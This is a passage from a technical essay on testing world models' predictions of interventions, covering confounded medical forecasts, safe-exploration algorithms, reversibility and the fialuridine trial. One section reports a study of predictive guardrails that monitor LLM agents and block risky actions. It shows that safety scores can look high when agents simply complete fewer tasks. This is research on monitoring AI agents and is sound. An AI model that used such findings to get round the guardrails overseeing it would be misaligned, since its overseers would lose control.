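- Run the action sequences that the model rates highest and see whether they succeed.

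Of these tests, running different actions from the same start tells us the most about an interventional prediction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all the tests together are still much weaker than a large test of optimised policies, which would be expensive on real hardware.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sign

In medicine, researchers can't reset a patient and try another drug. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of an empirical study of a medical world model. Most work in the field is retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

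A partial substitute for a trial is to test a model on effects whose direction is already known. The tester raises only the dose in a trained forecasting model's input and checks whether the forecast moves the right way. *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (2026) applied this kind of test to a valve, to heating and cooling settings, and to drugs given to patients. Fan and colleagues cite it for the point that accuracy on recorded actions does not show whether a model's predictions change in the right direction, or by the right amount, when the action changes. One model in the study responded correctly to dopamine but not to phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure, or remifentanil, an opioid painkiller.

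Confounding is a likely reason for such errors. Doctors give higher doses of a drug that raises blood pressure when a patient's pressure is falling, so high doses appear with low pressure in the records, much as the open relief valve appeared with high pressure in the tank's logs. A model can predict the next reading well by treating a high dose as a sign of severe illness. The test compares the model with textbook knowledge and involves no new patients, so it can reject a model that gets a known effect backwards but can't confirm a prediction about an effect nobody has measured.

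*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) examined the problem in a simulation, where the true effect is known. The simulated drug helps, with diminishing returns, and doctors give more of it to sicker patients. All the models without extra rules wrongly predicted that a higher dose would make patients worse. The world model's predicted change was −2.19 times the true change, so it predicted a decline of about 22 points for a patient who would have improved by 10. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, did worse, at −2.96 times.

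With rules added, the world model predicted a change in the right direction but only 6% of its true size. A simpler log-linear model with the rules predicted no change, and LightGBM still predicted a change in the wrong direction. When the simulation assigned doses at random instead, every model came close to the true change, and the plain world model predicted 75% of it without any rules. The random doses provided information about the size of the effect that the rules did not.

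The same experiment shows that forecast accuracy can mislead someone choosing between models. Across all the models, better forecasters tended to simulate new doses better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.71. But among versions of the world model, the correlation was −0.40 when sicker patients received higher doses, so a team that kept the best forecaster of several versions would have tended to keep a worse simulator of new doses.

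Researchers have tested some medical models on new data from real interventions. HealthFormer, a model of human physiology described by Fan and colleagues, predicted individual six-month changes in biomarkers in a personalised-nutrition trial held out from its training. This comes close to the three-part test, because the trial supplied both the intervention and the measured response.

Ultrasound guidance is easier to test because the action is a small movement of the probe and the result appears within seconds. One system, built on a learned model of how probe movements change the image, reached the intended view of the carotid artery in 86% of episodes reconstructed from past scans and in 83% of attempts on new volunteers, an encouragingly small drop. Another system planned a robot's probe movements and reached its target in 73.7% of trials on a phantom, an artificial body part. But these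 are success rates for whole guidance systems, which can correct a bad prediction after the next image arrives, while a doctor who has given a large dose of a drug may not be able to correct the mistake.

A medical model may also simulate an action that no hospital would take. Fan and colleagues cite an audit of 945,707 patient-hours of intensive-care records, in which some parts of a treatment always occurred together. Changing a single ventilator setting moved the model's prediction less than replacing the whole configuration with one recorded for a comparable patient. Comparing such a model with a real trial therefore requires that both make the same change.

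### Language models and missed risks

Language models can also act as world models, by predicting in words what will follow an action. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested several of them in simulated worlds with many interacting agents. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all did worse at predicting its size than a forecaster that always predicted no effect.

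Among predictions with the right direction, 17% to 35% were more than twice the true effect in one setting, and up to 44% were in another. Other predictions were too small, so multiplying them all by a single correction factor would not help. Skill at forecasting quantities also did not reliably carry over to predicting the direction of effects. GLM-5.3 was the best at the former but was behind another model, Sol, at the latter.

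A predictive guardrail uses such a model to predict the consequences of an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out, and may then warn the agent or block the action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prediction models on recorded runs of simulated office workflows and household tasks.

Many of the models had fairly high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen whenever risky actions are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags 10 of them, with no false alarms. It is right about 960 actions, so its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is 20%.

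Several models' recall fell sharply when they had to predict risk beyond the current action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively steady when it predicted later risks directly, and some other models' recall recovered at longer horizons. Part of the decline may come from having to predict the agent's next actions. The later labels describe what the agent went on to do in the recording, so a model could correctly predict the consequences of each action and still fail because it predicted a different action.

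Zhao and colleagues then tested guardrails on running agents. The table shows results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office workflows. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Guardrail | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Agent may consult the predictions | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Predictions can block actions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Same, but with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
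| Same, but with the predictions reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox replace the predictions | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Blocking made all four agents in the study safer on the office workflows, but it used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes). On the household tasks, it increased the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe for only one of the four agents.

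The result with reversed predictions shows the risk of using a guardrail's safety record to validate its world model. This guardrail blocked actions that the model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky, yet it had the highest safety score in the table. An agent that completes so few tasks probably has fewer opportunities to break a rule. The guardrail with irrelevant explanations kept the original verdicts, so its high score shows only that the agent did not need a sensible explanation to behave more safely.

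In the sandbox condition, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the outcome against the safety rules. Software makes small, reversible experiments like this easy to run. But these checks didn't prevent later violations, because testing one action gives little information about the actions that follow.

### What the tests left out

Most of these tests sampled ordinary outcomes, such as whether a robot completed its task or a patient's reading rose. A model can predict those well and still miss a rare accident. If five policies are tested with 20 real runs each, an accident that happens once in a thousand runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in those 100 runs. If it doesn't appear, a model that predicts the accident correctly gets the same score as one that cannot represent it.

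Average success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as missing a cup and breaking it. A video model could therefore match the real success rate exactly while predicting a harmless miss every time the real robot breaks the cup.

The Gemini and Veo study looked for dangerous behaviour inside its video simulator, which avoids physical damage. Yu and colleagues list the resulting safety evidence as qualitative, whereas the study's comparisons of policy performance are numerical. Engineers can use a hazard that appears in the simulator to decide what to examine on the robot. But if no hazard appears, the policy may be safe or the video model may be unable to generate the accident.

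Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model can keep all the information it needs to predict reward but lose information it needs for safety. For example, a robot may earn the same reward whether or not there is an obstacle just outside the camera's view. Training on reward does little to make the model retain information about the obstacle, and a test that scores only reward won't reveal the loss. Testers would have to score the predicted distance to the obstacle separately, including in runs where the robot doesn't hit anything.

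Searching for the model's mistakes would find some of them faster than sampling ordinary runs. Yu and colleagues recommend looking for action sequences that the model overrates, then executing a safe subset of them in the real environment or a trusted simulator. On a real robot, the safety filter has to remove sequences that might cause serious damage, so the error is measured only on the sequences that remain. The model's error on the removed sequences could be much larger.

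## How can the experiments be kept safe while the model is still unproven?

Even a small test can do serious harm, and experimenters can't rely on the world model's predictions to establish that it is safe, because the test is meant to check those predictions.

Experimenters usually keep the experiments safe without relying on the whole model. They start from an action they already know is safe and assume a limit on how quickly safety can change as the action changes. This can be enough to certify that a small change to the action is safe, even without predicting its effects.

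### Starting from a known safe action

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, works this way for actions that differ in one or more adjustable settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends it to several safety requirements at once.

Suppose a tank stands at 5 bar and the equipment downstream fails below 2 bar. A timer controls how long the valve stays open, and the operators can read the gauge only afterwards, so they can't stop early if the pressure gets too low. The safety measure is the pressure minus 2 bar, and it must not fall below a threshold of 0. Leaving the valve closed is safe, with a margin of 3 bar. The engineers assume that each extra minute of opening lowers the pressure by at most 2 bar. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant, L.

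SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

1. Estimate the safety measure. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the readings so far. This is a statistical method that gives an estimate for every setting, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the settings already tested. The lower bound is the estimate minus the uncertainty times a multiplier, β. If the estimate for a closed valve is 3.2 bar, the uncertainty is 0.1 and β is 2, the lower bound is 3.
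2. Certify the neighbours. A new setting joins the safe set if the lower bound at a certified setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least the threshold. Here 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so every opening of up to 1.5 minutes qualifies.
3. Choose a test. The candidates are settings in the safe set that might enlarge it if the result is as good as the upper bound allows, and settings that might turn out to perform best. The algorithm picks the candidate with the most uncertain result.
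4. Run the test, add the reading to the data and start again.

Say the engineers try 1.5 minutes and the lower bound there is 1.5 bar. Dividing by L gives 0.75 minutes, so they may go up to 2.25 minutes. The steps shrink as the margin does. If the pressure really falls by 1 bar a minute and the readings are exact, the next two tests will be at 2.25 and 2.625 minutes, with each step covering half the remaining distance to the failure point at 3 minutes.

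Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, such as 99%, every test in the series stays above the threshold. The proof requires a safe starting point, a correct L, noise without extreme outliers and a safety measure that is not too irregular for the Gaussian process. Under the same conditions, the search ends close to the best setting it can reach safely. But it can't cross an unsafe gap. If settings 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 are safe but those in between are not, a search that starts at 0 will never reach 6.

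SafeOpt was built to find settings that perform well, but a team validating a world model wants informative ones. The team can keep SafeOpt's safe set and change only the third step, choosing the test from that set on which rival models' predictions differ most.

### When the assumed limit is wrong

Now suppose the true L is 4 bar a minute. The 3 bar margin then guarantees safety for only 0.75 minutes. An opening of 1.5 minutes could lower the pressure by as much as 6 bar, more than the tank holds. The first test passed the calculation but was not guaranteed to be safe.

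The test may still go well, because L is meant to be the steepest possible rate and the pressure may fall more slowly at first. But a good first result doesn't show that L is right. Suppose the pressure falls by 1 bar a minute for the first 1.5 minutes and by 4 bar a minute after that. The first test leaves a margin of 1.5 bar, as before. The reading is accurate and gives no sign of trouble, so the engineers go on to 2.25 minutes. During the extra 0.75 minutes the pressure falls by another 3 bar, to 0.5 bar, and the equipment fails.

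A cautious team could assume a larger L, but it would then need more tests. If the pressure actually falls by a steady 1 bar a minute, covering 90% of the distance to the failure point takes 4 tests with L = 2, 9 with L = 4 and 22 with L = 10.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating L requires tests, and those tests must already be safe. The value therefore has to come from other knowledge, such as the width of the tank's valve, which limits how fast gas can escape. That limit is still an assumption about what the action does, but an engineer can check it by measuring the valve and applying some physics, without trusting the model fitted to the logs.

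### Tests on a flying drone

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) provided early evidence by using a modified SafeOpt to tune two settings of a small four-rotor drone's flight controller. In each test the drone had to move 1 metre, and the researchers scored its movement over 5 seconds. A pair of settings counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold based on the initial controller's performance. The threshold had to be lower than the initial controller's score, because without that margin SafeOpt could not have certified any nearby settings as safe.

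The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of settings, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. None of its 30 tests fell below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

The later experiments by Berkenkamp and colleagues included a serious crash. They were tuning a different controller and had again defined safety by performance, this time by how closely the drone kept to its target position. Aggressive settings scored well on that measure but also amplified noise in the sensor readings. After the crash, the researchers stopped the experiment and added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With both the performance and rotation limits in place, the search stopped before breaking either.

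The certificate therefore covers only the chosen safety measure. For the tank, a margin on pressure offers no protection if the danger is the gas from the valve. Choosing the right measure requires knowing how the system can fail, and the logged data may contain no examples of failure.

Which settings were safe also depended on the drone's speed. When the drone flew in circles, the researchers raised its speed only as far as they could use data from the earlier flights to certify some settings as safe. They went from 1 to 1.8 metres per second and stopped there because flying faster would have broken the limit on tracking error. Settings that worked well at the lower speed became unsafe at higher ones, where the drone needed a gentler controller.

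### How practical versions lost the guarantee

Both drone studies set β to 2 and left out L, using only the Gaussian process to decide which settings were safe. The proof, however, requires a β that depends on the RKHS norm of the true safety measure, a number that expresses how irregular that measure is. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the norm was 10, and the formula they recommend then gives a β of at least 10.

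With β = 2, the true function left the supposed bounds somewhere in about 27% of simulated data sets. Many of these errors are harmless, because they occur well above the threshold or in places the algorithm never tests. To see how many were harmful, Fiedler and colleagues ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started |
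|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Proven formula, norm underestimated at 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Proven formula, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Proven formula, norm overestimated at 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% |

On the worst function, the common shortcut led to an unsafe test in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The proven formula prevents these failures if the norm is right, but it makes the bounds so wide that almost a third of runs never start. Guessing a higher norm to be careful widens the bounds further, and guessing a lower one allows unsafe tests again. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the norm from what an engineer would know.

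They therefore propose Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which decides what is safe without using the Gaussian process. It subtracts the largest possible measurement error E from the reading, then subtracts L times the distance to the new setting. If the result is at least the threshold, the new setting is safe. For the tank, a measured margin of 3.2 bar with an error of at most 0.2 bar gives 3 bar, and with L = 2 this again certifies 1.5 minutes. The guarantee doesn't involve probability. If the starting point is safe and L and E are large enough, every test is safe.

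The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test next. If it is wrong, it may waste tests but can't make them dangerous. A world model can be validated in the same way. The unproven model can suggest which tests would be informative, while a separate, simpler rule determines which of them the team may run.

LoSBO also found better settings, getting on average 91% of the way from the safety threshold to the best possible value, compared with 82% for the proven formula with the correct norm. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real system. The absence of unsafe tests therefore shows that the method works when L is right, but the experiments didn't measure how often engineers will get L right.

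### Sequences of actions

SafeOpt treats each test as a separate event, after which the tank refills or the drone returns to its starting position. A robot crossing unfamiliar ground can't treat its moves as separate, because each one determines which moves are available next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves its policy.

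*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a rover collecting samples on Mars. A location can be safe in itself but have no safe way out. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, therefore adds a location to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the area already certified and return.

Earlier methods of this kind used Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP instead averages the measurements within a fixed distance of each location, and each new measurement takes the same small amount of computation. But the true values at two locations within that distance may differ by up to L times the distance. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.5, the margin of error cannot fall below 1, however many measurements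 the rover takes. A shorter distance reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements to average.

Murali and colleagues report that, on artificial maps and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe locations as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. Their proof assumes a finite map, a safe starting area and a known L. It also assumes that the rover's position after each move can be predicted exactly, which would not be true if its wheels slipped in sand. This is a strong assumption for testing a world model, because the test is meant to check predictions about the effects of actions.

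*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) drops that assumption. Its world model predicts a set of possible next states for each action instead of just one. An action is allowed only if every state in the set respects the safety limits and leaves at least one further allowed action.

Suppose the model predicts only that a certain opening will leave the tank's pressure between 1.8 and 3 bar. The lower limit is 2 bar, so the engineers are not allowed to try it. Data from some shorter openings then narrow the predicted range to between 2.4 and 2.8 bar. The engineers may now try the original opening, provided the operators have a safe next action at every pressure in that range.

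A more accurate model permits more actions, which provide data that further improve the model. The process ends when the permitted actions can no longer improve the model enough to permit new ones, a point Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. Some safe actions may never be permitted, because the team can't prove they are safe without data that only those actions would provide.

They also argue that the set of permitted actions can't grow without some assumption of continuity. All the data come from permitted actions, so unless these data limit the possible effects of forbidden actions, those actions will look as dangerous after a thousand tests as they did at the start.

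Yang and colleagues report that the method caused no safety violations on standard control tasks and reached the equilibrium in a few rounds. It requires a system without randomness and the ability to start a run from any state. More importantly, the set of possible next states must contain the true one. If an engineer took the tank's fitted model and added a generous 2 bar either way, the predicted range after a full opening at 4 bar would be 5 to 9 bar. The true result is 1 bar, so the method would allow an opening that breaks the equipment. The range has to come from known limits on the model's error, which a good fit to past data doesn't provide.

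### Switching to a safe policy in time

Larger problems have too many states to list. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as one trained cautiously in a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the robot try a new policy and returns control to the safe one before the risk becomes too high.

The experimenters first set a budget for the total cost of unsafe behaviour in a run. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of what will follow if the robot takes the action and then switches to the safe policy. The forecast includes a penalty wherever the world model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4, and the forecast is 5. The total is 9, so the new action can go ahead. If the forecast is 7, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over.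 (The full method also gives less weight to later costs.)

The new policy learns mainly inside the world model, where a simulated run ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over. This gives the new policy an incentive to find better routes that don't trigger a takeover. The real runs then provide data to correct the model.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the system behaved differently from the one used to train the safe policy. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning in all five. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit on average from start to finish, and it ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy.

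The safety proof requires that the system's behaviour and costs change no faster than known limits, that the noise follow a normal distribution, that the model's error bounds contain the truth, and that the starting policy be safe in every world those bounds allow. The working version estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice, but the networks could all make the same mistake, as the candidate models did in the audit by Khanzadeh and colleagues. The networks would then disagree little where the error was large.

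The limit also applies to the expected total cost of a run, not to its worst possible outcome. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, a policy that crashes in 1% of runs is within the limit. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. That may be acceptable for a toy car that the researchers can return to the start, but not for a chemical plant.

### When one mistake costs too much

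All these methods need an assumption that connects untested actions to tested ones. A simple argument shows that no method can do without such an assumption if losses have no upper limit.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B, and nobody has tried either. In one possible world, A causes a catastrophe with loss M and B is harmless. In the other, B causes the catastrophe and A is harmless. The data so far are the same in both worlds, so the agent's method must choose A with the same probability p in each. The expected loss is pM in the first world and (1 − p)M in the second. These add up to M, so any method has an expected loss of at least M/2 in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin gives M/2 in both, which is the lowest worst-case expected loss any method can achieve.

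In Yu's example of an untried action, one trial settled a similar question without causing harm. Trying A here would also reveal which world the agent is in, but in the first world the trial would cause the catastrophe.

An agent can reasonably learn by trial and error if its losses are limited. Suppose it faces the same choice 1,000 times, between a harmless action and one that loses M. If it tosses a coin the first time and then sticks with the harmless action, its expected total loss is M/2. That is 0.0005 per choice if M is 1, and 500 per choice if M is a million. More repetitions reduce the average, but no fixed number is enough to keep it low if M has no upper limit, and some catastrophes prevent any repetition.

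A guarantee that holds with 99% probability has the same weakness. The remaining 1% can add up to M/100 to the expected loss, so the expected loss has no limit if M has none.

Trying a small version of A doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because the small version could be just as catastrophic. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as a known L. Under that assumption, A can't be catastrophic if it is within the certified distance of an action that people know to be safe. If the assumption is wrong, that conclusion may not hold.

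### Abstaining or asking for help

The argument assumes that the agent has to choose A or B. If it can decline both for a known loss c, the worst loss is c instead of M/2. For example, an automatic controller might hand over to a human operator or keep a plant running as before.

An agent learns nothing from abstaining, so it keeps incurring the penalty c. After 1,000 abstentions, the total penalty is 1,000c and the agent still can't identify the harmless action. Abstaining also works only where doing nothing is safe. A controller that leaves a relief valve closed because it can't confidently predict the effect of opening it may let the tank burst.

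Asking a mentor who knows the answer is a better remedy, when one is available. If a question carries a penalty c, the agent can accept that penalty once and choose correctly whenever the same choice comes up again. But situations rarely repeat exactly, and if the answer in one gives no information about the next, the agent has to ask every time.

A controller may rarely need to query its mentor if it can rely on an assumption about how situations are related. Suppose the operators must keep the valve closed below a certain pressure and open above it, but the controller hasn't been given that pressure. Once the mentor has answered "closed" at 4 bar and "open" at 10, the controller can act alone below 4 and above 10. It queries the mentor only at pressures in between, and each answer narrows that range.

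If pressures arrive independently at random from the same range, the controller needs to ask about the nth one only if it is closer to the boundary than all earlier pressures on the same side. The chance of this is at most 2/n, which adds up to an average of no more than 14 questions over 1,000 decisions, and the controller never makes a dangerous choice. Without the assumption of a single boundary, it would need up to 1,000 questions. If that assumption is false, for instance because opening the valve between 11 and 12 bar causes a damaging vibration, the controller will open it there without asking.

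The controller also needs a reliable rule for when to ask the mentor. In this example, the rule depends only on the pressures for which the mentor has given an answer. Asking only when the world model is uncertain would be riskier, because a model can be confident and wrong, like the one fitted to the tank's logs.

Finally, the mentor has to know the answer. An experienced engineer can probably say when to open a relief valve, but the mentor may have no more information than the agent about an action that nobody has tried. If the mentor's advice comes from the same past data, the advice is the same in both worlds, and asking for it doesn't reduce the worst-case loss. The agent must then abstain, if that is safe, or rely on an assumption that it can't fully test.

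## How can one tell in advance that an action can be undone?

When someone calls an experiment "reversible", they may be making any of three claims:

- They can stop the action.
- They can return the system to its former state.
- They can make good the harm done in the meantime.

Closing a relief valve stops gas from escaping, but the pressure stays low unless something refills the tank. Switching the power back on after a ten-minute cut returns a town's grid to its former state, but it doesn't revive a patient who died because a ventilator lost power. Some actions can't be stopped but can still be reversed later. If a timer controls the valve, for example, nobody can close it early, but a compressor can restore the pressure afterwards.

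Whether a system has returned to its former state also depends on what that state includes. An engineer who lists only voltages and currents will conclude that the power cut was fully reversible. The list must include everything that matters to the people affected.

### A safe state can be a trap

Suppose a rover is exploring four places on Mars. It can drive back and forth between its base and a ridge. From the ridge it can also slide into a hollow, whose sides are too steep to climb. The only way out of the hollow leads into a ravine, where the rover would break.

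A rover can sit safely in the hollow, but once it enters, it must either stay there for good or drive into the ravine.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, rule out such traps in the same way as Murali and colleagues' rover algorithm, by requiring a safe route to each place and a safe route back. One can find the places with a safe route back by starting a list with only the base, then repeatedly adding every safe place from which one move leads to a place already on the list, until the list stops growing. This adds the ridge in the first round but never adds the hollow.

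| Place | Safe in itself? | Safe route there? | Safe route back? | May the rover go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ridge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hollow | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ravine | no | no | no | no |

Turchetta and colleagues combined this rule with the gradual expansion of a safe set and tested the method on a simulated rover, using real Martian terrain data. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that avoided steep slopes but did not require a way back soon got stuck. Another version required a way back but had no slope limit, so it planned as if the terrain were flat and attempted an unsafe move at the crater. The full method explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

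A car or a drone moves continuously and may need time to turn around. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule to such systems. A point qualifies if it lies on a safe path that starts in a known safe region and ends in a known safe region within a fixed time, so the system doesn't have to return to its exact starting point.

Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a system that can't be explored this way, a pendulum that turns in only one direction. By the time it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision. They exclude such systems from their guarantee of full exploration.

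### When the way back is uncertain

Many methods of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This property is called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems don't have it. For example, a crashed helicopter can't take off again.

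They replace it with a weaker requirement. Suppose someone recalls the agent at time T. The agent's plan is acceptable if there is a return plan for which

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ,

where δ is a probability chosen in advance, such as 98%.

This requirement applies to whole plans, because the same state can be acceptable in one plan and too risky in another. Suppose the rover has a 10% chance of sliding into the hollow on each trip to the ridge. It can still get home with probability 0.9 after one trip, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. If δ is 0.8, a plan with two trips meets the requirement and a plan with three does not, although both visit the same places.

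The agent must also be able to identify the return plan. A medical team might know that one of two antidotes works, but not which, and have time to give only one. A cure exists, but the team has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to argue that knowing a way back exists is not enough.

Their requirement is generally intractable to check exactly, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it in a simulation of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, measuring how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map. Without a return requirement, the rover promptly got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 98%, 12,660 at 90%, and 35,975 at 70%. Requiring a way back therefore helped the rover learn more, although a strict requirement limited how far it could go.

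### The claim that an action is reversible is also a prediction

These methods all depend on knowing where each action leads. Turchetta et al. and Prajapat et al. assume that the system's dynamics are known. Moldovan and Abbeel allow uncertainty, but calculate the probability of return from the agent's own beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that the rover has a 98% chance of climbing out of a crater, entering the crater satisfies a requirement that the probability of return be at least 98%.

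"This action can be undone" is an interventional prediction about two steps, the action and then the undo step:

P(return | do(action), then do(undo)).

Relying on the unproven world model for this prediction is as circular as relying on it to show that a test is safe.

Learning reversibility from past data doesn't remove the problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced a method in 2021 that estimates which of two states usually comes first. If an intact glass always comes before a broken one in the data, the method gives the pair a score near 1 and treats the change as irreversible. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so that pair gets a score near 0.5 and counts as reversible.

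Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal note in *Learning to Undo* (2025) that this score depends on the behaviour that produced the recordings and can be wrong in both directions. If nobody in the recordings ever closed a door, opening one will look irreversible. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous. Suppose a tank's pressure falls and rises equally often in the recordings because another team runs a compressor whenever the pressure gets low. The method will classify venting gas as reversible, but if the compressor is off during the test, the pressure won't recover.

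Sorstkins and colleagues instead propose estimating reversibility by recording how often the agent returns to the same state within a few steps of each action. Their method penalises actions from which the agent rarely returns. It also rolls the agent back to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

They tested the method in two simple simulated worlds, with 100,000 runs of each version. In one, an agent walks along a cliff. In the other, a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger, and trying to do either in the wrong place is illegal.

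| Version | Falls per run, cliff | Illegal actions per run, taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | 110.217 |
| Learned estimate only | 2.378 | 111.805 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 0.069 |

Rollback prevented nearly all the failures, while the learned estimate alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning. But rollback works here because the simulator can always restore the previous state. The method doesn't predict whether an action can be undone, and Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have a rollback step.

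The taxi scores also seem to leave out the penalty for any action that was undone. The average score improved from −1,653 with ordinary learning to −567 with the full method. But the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per run, about the same as the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning, so the taxi had apparently not learned to avoid them. The reported score is possible only if undone steps carry no penalty. If each had carried the usual 10-point penalty for an illegal action, the average would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than ordinary learning. In a real system, returning to the previous state would often not reverse all of the harm.

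### Fialuridine: harm that continued after the drug stopped

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave fialuridine, an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, to 15 patients. They planned to treat each patient for six months and could stop the drug at any time. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US health department commissioned, describes what happened.

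During the first eight weeks, patients reported only fairly mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. After 13 weeks, one patient entered hospital with a failing liver, although he had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier. The researchers then stopped all treatment, but six more patients developed severe toxicity over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

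The investigators, McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995), report in *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* that patients' livers continued to deteriorate after treatment ended. The probable cause was widespread damage to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Stopping the drug didn't repair this damage.

Earlier trials of fialuridine had treated patients for two or four weeks. The fatal trial treated patients for longer, but some of the earlier trials had used daily doses 4 to 10 times as high. In the four-week trial, all 24 patients completed treatment without a change of dose. Animal studies had not shown major toxicity either, and *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* describes the drug's toxicity as extremely species-selective.

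The drug's benefit was often reversible. Nine patients in the four-week trial had no detectable virus after treatment, but it had returned in six of them a year later. Someone who looked only at the virus could have concluded that the drug's effects wear off.

The four-week trial included six months of follow-up, during which signs of delayed harm appeared. One patient developed numbness five months after his last dose. Another died four months after finishing treatment, following gall-bladder surgery that complicated the diagnosis. The investigators discussed this death at length with other experts but did not attribute it to the drug. The Institute of Medicine, with hindsight, calls it the first unequivocal fialuridine death. All 24 patients had taken the drug, so the investigators had no untreated group in which to see how often such problems occurred without it.

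The usual warning sign of liver damage, a rise in liver enzymes in the blood, was also ambiguous, because these enzymes can rise when a hepatitis treatment is working. The researchers left them out of the rules for reducing the dose to avoid stopping a successful treatment too early. Including them might not have helped, because according to the Institute of Medicine the enzymes less than doubled in the fatal cases.

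The first ten patients joined the final trial within a month, without the usual delay to watch for toxicity. The first severe case appeared more than nine weeks after all ten had started treatment. Starting them one at a time, 13 weeks apart, would have exposed fewer people before that first case, but enrolment alone would have taken more than two years.

Official bodies disagreed about whether the researchers should have been more cautious. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel said the deaths were apparently "an unavoidable accident". The US Food and Drug Administration had warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules, and that following those rules could have made the trials more cautious. The Institute of Medicine largely sided with the investigators, judging them by what they knew at the time.

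### Checks before relying on an undo step

To test an undo step, a team must first take an action that it may not be able to undo. It can partly avoid this problem by starting with a version so small that its effects would be acceptable even if permanent. If even the smallest useful version would be unacceptable as a permanent change, the team should treat the action as irreversible, which may be a reason to delay it.

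The engineers could lower the tank pressure by 0.1 bar, refill the tank and check the gauge. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, a novice flying a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and puts it straight back down. The novice then practises steering, but stays low enough to land safely by switching off the motor.

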